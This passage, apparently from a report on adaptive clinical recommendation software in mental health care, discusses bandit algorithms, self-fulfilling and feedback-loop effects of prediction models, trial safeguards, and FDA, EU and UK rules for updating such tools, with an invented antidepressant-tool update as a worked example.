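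An upper confidence bound reduces this risk because the uncertainty bonus stays large for an option few patients have tried. With k = 2, A's score in the example is 0.40 + 2 × 0.11 = 0.62. B's score starts higher but falls below 0.62 after about 65 more patients, and the algorithm then recommends A again.

Standard versions of the bonus assume that each option's effectiveness stays constant, so a system using them can be slow to adapt when that effectiveness changes. Changing the proportion of patients assigned to each option over time can also distort comparisons. If most control patients joined early and most treated patients joined later, a general improvement in patients' circumstances will look like an effect of treatment. Randomly assigning some patients throughout allows comparisons between groups from the same period.

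### The ethics of continued random assignment

The case for assigning some treatments at random is strongest when the evidence is weak. After 20 patients on each drug, nobody knows which is better, so a clinician could not reliably have chosen better for a patient who was randomly assigned to A. Random assignment also helps later patients, because the service finds its mistakes sooner. Clinicians already prescribe different drugs to similar patients, but much of that variation doesn't help anyone learn which drug works better.

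The main objection is that patients come to a clinic for help, and a clinician should not give them a treatment that looks worse in order to improve a system. This objection gets stronger as evidence accumulates. If the 15-point gap in the example persisted with 200 patients on each drug, it would be three standard errors wide, and continuing to assign many patients to A would be hard to defend. Random assignment during routine care is also a form of research, so patients should know about it and be able to refuse.

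The harm to patients depends on how different the treatments are. If A's response rate is really 5 percentage points lower than B's, giving A to 20 percent of patients means 10 fewer responses per 1,000 patients than giving everyone B. That may be acceptable if it helps find errors sooner, but not if A also carries a serious risk. The stakes were low in Vibe Up, where every student could use all the programs after two weeks, but they are higher for a patient assigned to the wrong antidepressant.

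A reasonable compromise is to randomize only between treatments that are safe for the patient, acceptable to them and close in estimated benefit. The service could randomize a smaller share of patients as evidence accumulates, but continue randomizing a few to detect later changes.

### Predictions that make themselves look accurate

A locked model can also affect the outcomes used to judge it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people dying of cancer, so it uses a model to reserve treatment for those likely to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and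 the model appears to work well.

The same could happen in a mental health service with too few therapists. In this invented example, half of the patients have a good forecast and half a poor one. The service used to give everyone intensive therapy, but now gives it only to patients with a good forecast.

| Who gets intensive therapy | Recovery, good forecast | Recovery, poor forecast | Recovery overall | AUC |
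|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with a good forecast | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The recovery rate falls by 10 percentage points, but the model ranks patients better than before. A manager who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this must happen in a simple case with two groups of patients. Before the model arrives, the service treats everyone or no one. Afterward, it treats only the group with the better forecast, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment does not harm either group, the AUC will stay the same or rise. The new policy is harmful if everyone used to receive the treatment and the group that lost it would have benefited. If nobody received it before, the same rise in AUC can be a sign of benefit. How accurate the model was beforehand makes no difference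 to this result.

A system that gives more help to patients with a poor forecast, as StratCare does, can have the opposite problem. If the extra help raised recovery in the poor-forecast group from 40 to 50 percent, the AUC in the example would fall from 0.60 to 0.55. The service might then withdraw a useful model because its forecasts seemed to be getting worse.

Calibration does reveal the change in the therapy example, because the model predicts 40 percent recovery in a group where only 20 percent now recover. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model that was well calibrated before use can remain so only if using it changes no one's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. Poor calibration after release can therefore be a sign of drift, harm or success. Ordinary recalibration would lower the forecast to 20 percent, making it accurate again but also making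 the decision to withhold therapy look even more justified.

Once a service stops treating a group, it may miss later improvements in the treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this risk for patients whom a model excludes from ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If nobody in the group receives ECMO, new data cannot show that it has improved enough to help them.

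van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under each treatment, or the difference between treatments, and trials that randomly give some clinicians access to the model. Comparing outcomes before and after release is weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Retraining can turn these effects into a feedback loop. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues studied what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a risk score on data from patients whose care depended on the previous version. The scores may settle at a point where they predict their own effect, or alternate between two values.

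An invented example shows how they can alternate. A group of patients has a 40 percent risk of relapse without extra support and a 20 percent risk with it. The clinic offers support to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30 percent.

| Version | Predicted risk | Support offered? | Actual relapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2, trained on version 1's patients | 20% | No | 40% |
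| 3, trained on version 2's patients | 40% | Yes | 20% |

Each version of the model is accurate for the patients it learned from but wrong about the patients it is used on. This happens when the forecast changes the treatment, the treatment changes the outcome, and the developers retrain the model without taking the treatment into account. Recording who received support helps, but the developers also need data on similar patients who did not receive it. Random assignment is the most reliable way to get that data.

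Errors can also spread through clinicians' records. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two papers by Adam and colleagues (2020 and 2022) on feedback between health care models and their future data, and on errors that grow when developers update models already in use. Suppose a model learns from clinicians' records to classify patients as standard or complex. Each version makes 10 new errors per 100 patients and also repeats any errors in its training records. If clinicians accept half of the wrong classifications and record them as correct, the error rate rises from 10 percent in the first version to 15 percent in the second and 17.5 percent in the third, then levels off at 20 percent. If they accept 80 percent, it levels off at 50 percent.

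The growth depends on how often clinicians accept wrong advice and on whether the records contain an independent check. A questionnaire that the patient fills in gives some protection, because the score does not simply repeat the model's classification. It does not protect against the alternating forecasts in the relapse example, where the outcomes are real.

An update can be useful and still make a bias worse. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that this could happen when image and language models were retrained on data shaped by their earlier versions. The bias stayed within limits if the model remained consistently calibrated. The study did not test medical models.

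### Safeguards in the trials

Vibe Up set no minimum or maximum share of students for any program. A 10 percent minimum would have put at least 128 students in the control program instead of 93, making the comparisons more reliable while leaving participants only slightly worse off. In StayWell, the separate random group served a similar purpose, since every type of message had a one-in-seven chance of being chosen each day.

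Vibe Up's stopping rule required a significant difference between the best and second-best programs at each level of distress. The researchers checked the results after the fourth and eighth mini-trials, using stricter thresholds to limit false positives from repeated checks. The results never met the criterion, so the trial ran to its planned limit. If one program had clearly been best at one level of distress, the plan allowed the researchers to remove it from later mini-trials so that the algorithm could rank the remaining programs. Later students would then have had to wait two weeks for the program already known to be best, which conflicts with the aim of benefiting participants during the trial.

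People handled emergencies in both trials. Vibe Up excluded students with high levels of suicidal thoughts and had clinical psychologists on call. An independent board could recommend changing or stopping the trial. StayWell's software flagged words related to suicide or violence, and staff reviewed the alerts within 24 hours. Nineteen of the 20 alerts were false, including some triggered by "skills", which contains "kill", and "San Diego", which contains "die". The other came from a participant who had written about dying. The lead researcher checked that the person was safe and sent crisis contacts.

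These checks could not show whether the algorithm was working as intended. Because of a coding error, 97 people in StayWell's learning group did not receive the messages the algorithm should have chosen, and the researchers removed them from the analysis. In a clinic, such an error could affect treatment for weeks before anyone noticed it in patients' outcomes. Staff could find it sooner by regularly comparing the options patients received with those the algorithm was supposed to choose.

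## Rules for recommendation software that changes after release

After a developer retrains a recommendation system, clinicians may get different advice from software that looks the same. Whether anyone outside the company must check the new version depends on the country and on whether the software legally counts as a medical device there.

### When US law treats software as a device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The law firm Covington lists the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

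1. Its purpose does not include analyzing medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

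In January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced the FDA's 2022 guidance and changed how the agency interprets these criteria. The main change concerns the third criterion. Under the old guidance, software that gave one recommendation instead of a list was a device. The FDA now intends not to regulate such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It has not defined "clinically appropriate".

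Lawyers disagree about whether software that gives a single recommendation meets the third criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, argue that it still fails and that the FDA is merely choosing not to act. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), such software may meet the criterion. Developers can sell it without review either way, but if Gonzalez and Newberger are right, the FDA could start requiring review without any change in the law.

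The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. It no longer intends to enforce its rules against software that estimates long-term heart risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, though it would still regulate software that forecasts heart risk over the next 24 hours. To meet the fourth criterion, developers can now summarize their general method and put the most useful information first. The FDA commissioner presented these changes as a way to promote AI, but the guidance does not mention AI.

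### Would an antidepressant tool be exempt?

Suppose a US company sells a tool that predicts a patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and shows the clinician a ranked list. Its neural network uses the patient's age, PHQ-9 answers, other illnesses and earlier treatments.

| Criterion | Why the tool might pass | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | It uses only questionnaires and medical history | It would fail if the company added brain scans or continuous smartwatch data |
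| 2. Medical information | All its inputs are relevant to treating depression | Adding an input such as local unemployment would be harder to justify |
| 3. Recommendations to professionals | It offers several options and the clinician chooses | The FDA may count a predicted response as a specific treatment output |
| 4. Independent review | The choice is rarely urgent, and the clinician can see the inputs | The clinician cannot trace the ranking to a guideline or an accepted study |

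The third criterion is the most uncertain. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* lists software that "predicts a patient's response to clinical intervention" among the FDA's examples of regulated devices, and PETRUSHKA does this. On the other hand, Arnold & Porter cites an FDA example of software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, including possible medications, which a clinician has to finalize. The plan takes account of other illnesses, age, sex and preferences, and PETRUSHKA uses similar information. One possible difference is that a treatment plan can follow existing guidelines, while a predicted chance of remission is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

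The fourth criterion is also a problem. The FDA wants recommendations to come from "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed literature, and Covington points out that the agency has not addressed proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. The company could list the facts behind each ranking, but in the experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, such lists made wrong advice more persuasive.

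Showing only the top drug would not help. Several antidepressants are usually suitable, and *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, concludes that a single recommendation still fails the third criterion when other options are appropriate. The tool could also lose its exemption if it showed patients the ranking, because the exemption covers only software for professionals. Adding genetic data, as the PRADA trial will do with PETRUSHKA, could affect the exemption too. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the FDA would regulate even the heart-risk score if it used genetic variants without an established link to the recommendation.

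The FDA will therefore probably treat the company's tool as a device. There is a stronger case for exempting a module that only applies published guidelines, like the one in Aifred's software. Since the FDA assesses each function of a product separately, a single product could contain both an exempt function and a regulated one.

### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a regulated device generally needs new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model that needs retraining every year could therefore require a new application every year. In December 2022, Congress gave makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then release the changes the plan covers without applying again.

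FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the contents of a plan in detail. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, which keeps the same three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often it will happen. The 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
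- The **modification protocol** explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the limits a new version must meet before anyone has seen the results.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, and of all the changes together.

Under the 2024 guidance, developers should keep test data away from the people building the model, and should generally take it from different sites than the training data. They should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original catches small losses that add up over several updates. If each update were allowed to lower the AUC by 0.01, five updates could take it from 0.68 to 0.63 without any of them failing the comparison with the previous version.

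If a version misses a limit, the maker should record the failure and not release that version. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the maker can repeat the test only if the cause had nothing to do with the plan itself. One such cause might be a clinic sending its questionnaire scores in the wrong format.

Some changes still need a new application. In one of the FDA's invented examples, a company that makes skin-lesion software for clinicians wants to offer a version to patients, which its plan did not cover. In another, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results by a different standard from the one in its protocol. Both companies would have to apply again. By the same logic, the maker of a depression tool could not extend it to teenagers under a plan for adults, or change the measure of success from PHQ-9 scores to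 90 days of filled prescriptions. A company that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

It is unclear whether any mental health recommendation system has an FDA-authorized plan for changes after release. Buyers can check a particular product's authorization letter, where the FDA names any such plan, and its public summary, where the FDA recommends describing it. Exempt software cannot have such a plan, because the FDA authorizes plans only as part of a device's application.

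### Updates without human review

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software updates itself, including continually learning models. It treats these plans as more complex and suggests that makers set boundaries on what the software may change and state whether every clinic will get the same update or each clinic's version will adapt to its own patients. When the 2024 guidance came out, all AI devices on the US market were locked, according to Healthcare Dive.

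Automatic updates are hard to test in depression care because outcomes take so long to measure. If a model changes every week and remission takes 12 weeks to measure, the model will have changed about 12 times before anyone knows how the first patients did. A maker could limit how much the recommendations may change in a month and have the software return to its last tested version if it reaches that limit. This would prevent sudden changes, but would not show whether the gradual ones helped patients.

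Software that adapts to one clinic may fit that clinic's patients better, but a clinic with 200 patients a year cannot provide much evidence that it does. If 40 clinics each have their own version, the maker also has to monitor all 40.

### An update, step by step

The following update is invented, and its thresholds are illustrative. The antidepressant tool now has FDA authorization and a plan that allows yearly retraining. Forty clinics use it.

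The company retrains the model on patients who started treatment by the end of June 2025. It tests the new version on 2,400 patients who started between October 2025 and March 2026, at clinics that supplied no training data. Every test patient has had 12 weeks to reach remission.

**Comparison.** The company runs both versions on the test patients:

| Measure | Limit | Old version | New version |
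|---|---|---|---|
| Remissions as a share of the number predicted | 90–110% | 84% | 98% |
| Same measure for the least accurate drug | 85–115% | 76% | 91% |
| AUC | No more than 0.02 below the old version or the original | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Largest gap between predicted and actual remission in any patient group | 5 percentage points | 9 points | 7 points |

The new version is better than the old one on every measure but still fails the last. Among 300 patients over 65, it predicted that 45 percent would reach remission, and 38 percent did. Under the plan, the company cannot release it, so clinics have to keep using the worse version. The company could ask the FDA to authorize the new version separately, or try again with more data. Meanwhile, it should warn clinics that the old version's predictions are too high.

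A 5-point limit may also be too strict for groups of this size. If ten separate groups each had 300 patients and a 40 percent remission rate, a perfectly calibrated model would exceed the limit by chance in at least one group about 55 percent of the time. A better rule would allow for the uncertainty in each group's result, but it would also miss some real errors.

The company adds data on older patients, retrains the model and tests it on 2,400 new patients. It cannot keep testing versions on the same patients until one passes, because a version could then pass by luck. This time, all the results are within the limits.

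The two versions ranked different drugs first for 360 of the new test patients (15 percent). The top-ranked drug differed for 90 of the 300 patients over 65 (30 percent), compared with 270 of the 2,100 younger patients (13 percent).

The tests do not show whether the changed advice is better. Suppose 110 of the 360 patients had received the old version's first choice and 70 the new version's. With a remission rate of about 40 percent, the confidence interval for the difference between these groups would extend about 15 percentage points either way. Confounding by indication could also distort the comparison.

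**Silent running.** For four weeks, the new version makes predictions, but clinicians see only those of the old version. At one clinic, the two versions recommend different first-choice treatments for 35 percent of patients instead of the expected 15 percent. The company finds that the clinic's new intake form leaves earlier treatments blank and that the model treats a blank as "none". Silent running can catch such faults quickly, but it cannot show how patients would do on different drugs.

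**Staged release.** The company gives the new version to four randomly chosen clinics, then to 20, and finally to all 40. It waits at least 16 weeks between stages so that 12-week outcomes are available for some patients. If the first four clinics treat 200 patients, the advice will change for only about 30 of them. If the changed advice raised the share of those 30 who stop their drug from 25 to 35 percent, only three more patients would stop, so this stage can reveal only serious problems.

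The second stage is more informative because only half of the clinics have the new version. If each half has 1,000 patients, the versions would disagree about roughly 150 patients in each. Comparing remission between these two groups of patients avoids confounding by indication, because the version their clinicians saw was assigned at random. The confidence interval for the difference would still extend at least 11 percentage points either way, so only a large benefit or harm would be clear.

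**Rollback.** The company keeps the old version ready and sets rules for returning to it, for example if the share of patients who stop treatment early rises by 10 percentage points or if an investigation links a serious injury to the new advice. Switching the software back is quick, but patients will already be taking drugs the new version recommended. Clinicians need a list of these patients so they can review each one. They should not stop the drugs automatically, since many patients may be doing well and stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. If both versions seem unsafe, clinicians should stop using the tool and follow ordinary guidelines.

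The 2024 guidance prompts makers to consider a rollback plan. It does not specifically recommend silent running or staged release, so a maker could follow it without doing either.

### What clinicians should see

A useful notice for this update might read: "Version 2.0 replaces version 1.0 today. We retrained it on more recent patients because version 1.0 overestimated remission. The first-ranked drug changes for about 15 percent of patients, and for 30 percent of those over 65. We do not yet know whether the new choices lead to more remissions."

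Clinicians also need to know when an update has changed the recommendation for an individual patient. When someone returns for a second visit, the screen could show that version 1.0 had ranked another drug first. Otherwise, a clinician might think that the patient's latest answers, rather than the update, had changed the advice. A new ranking alone is not a reason to change a treatment that is working.

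In the FDA's guidance, "should" means a recommendation, not a legal requirement. But once the agency has authorized a plan, the maker has to follow it, so a promise in the plan has more force than the same suggestion in the guidance. For regulated devices in the United States, the position is roughly this:

| What clinicians need | Status |
|---|---|
| The version in use | Makers must give a new version a new device identifier if the label has to carry one. Showing the version beside each result is only something for them to consider. |
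| What changed and how well it works | The FDA recommends this information and can require labeling needed for safe use. |
| Which groups the change affects | The FDA recommends testing relevant groups and prompts makers to consider how to disclose known biases. |
| Which patients would get different advice | The FDA prompts makers to consider running past patients through the new version and reporting important differences. |
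| A way to report harm | Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused. A report button inside the software is only a proposal. |
| A way to refuse or stop an update | The FDA prompts makers to consider an opt-out and a rollback plan, but does not generally require either. |

If clinics can opt out of updates, some may keep using an outdated version for years. The maker could instead let a clinic delay an update for a fixed period, which would give it time to read the notice and check the new version on its own patients. The maker could also let the clinic turn off the recommendations at any time.

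### European and British rules

In the European Union, software that informs treatment decisions is usually a medical device that an independent body must assess. The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. After a political agreement in May 2026 to amend the Act, the law firm Taylor Wessing confirmed that these duties will cover AI medical devices.

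The same amendments delayed the duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028, according to Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported in July that the amendments were in force, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October, states that the Act will take full effect in 2028. The existing rules for medical devices continue to apply in the meantime.

Like the US system, the AI Act allows for changes planned before release. A maker must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial change, but if the system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker specified in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act goes further than the FDA's recommendations on human control by requiring that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard its output and stop it.

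The delay has critics on different sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mostly postponed them instead of fixing them. The delay also leaves patients without the Act's extra protections for another year. The rules could change again. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*, written before the amendments passed, describes a separate proposal to remove AI medical devices from the high-risk category.

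In Great Britain, software for treating disease generally falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. The AI Act does not apply to software sold only there. Since June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices after release and report serious incidents. In 2023, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published non-binding principles for change control plans. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

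A company selling the same depression tool in all three markets may find it most practical to write one detailed plan. It would still need to check each country's rules before every release, because a change that one regulator has approved in advance may need a new assessment elsewhere.

### Faster tools or closer checks

One argument for exemptions is that they allow faster corrections. The old version in the example overestimated remission by about a fifth. If the tool were exempt, the company could recalibrate it within days, but a regulated company whose plan did not cover the change might have to wait for a new authorization. University teams may not be able to afford the authorization process. Patients who wait for a better tool still go through the usual trial and error to find a treatment.

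The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) responds to possible FDA rules for generative AI devices, which produce text or other content. It warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It says this could happen "in either direction", which could include rules that are too loose as well as too strict.

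The case against exemptions is that updates might get no outside review. The maker of an exempt tool does not have to set limits in advance, show the FDA its test results or publish a summary. It could change the first-ranked drug for 15 percent of patients without telling anyone. The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians can review each recommendation, but in the experiments on wrong advice, many failed to correct it. A change in the model would be even harder for them to notice, since each clinician sees only a small share of the patients it is used for.

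Gonzalez and Newberger see merit in both arguments. They think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it is now putting innovation ahead of safety, and warn that poorly validated risk scores could harm patients. Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) reports that the FDA relaxed its rules and withdrew guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on the same day.

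FDA review would not solve every problem either. The hypothetical update met all its limits before anyone knew whether the changed advice was better. Still, the plan stopped a version that was inaccurate for older patients and left a record of why. The strongest argument for regulation is therefore that it makes errors easier to find, even though authorization does not prove that the recommendations help.

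RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. Congress would create separate rules for these models, somewhere between the regulation of commercial devices and no regulation. This could suit a university clinic like the one in Trier, but not a company selling a tool to thousands of practices.

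The US rules may change again soon. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after release. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. When health services buy a tool, exempt or not, they can already require version notices, tests on recent patients and a working rollback in the contract.
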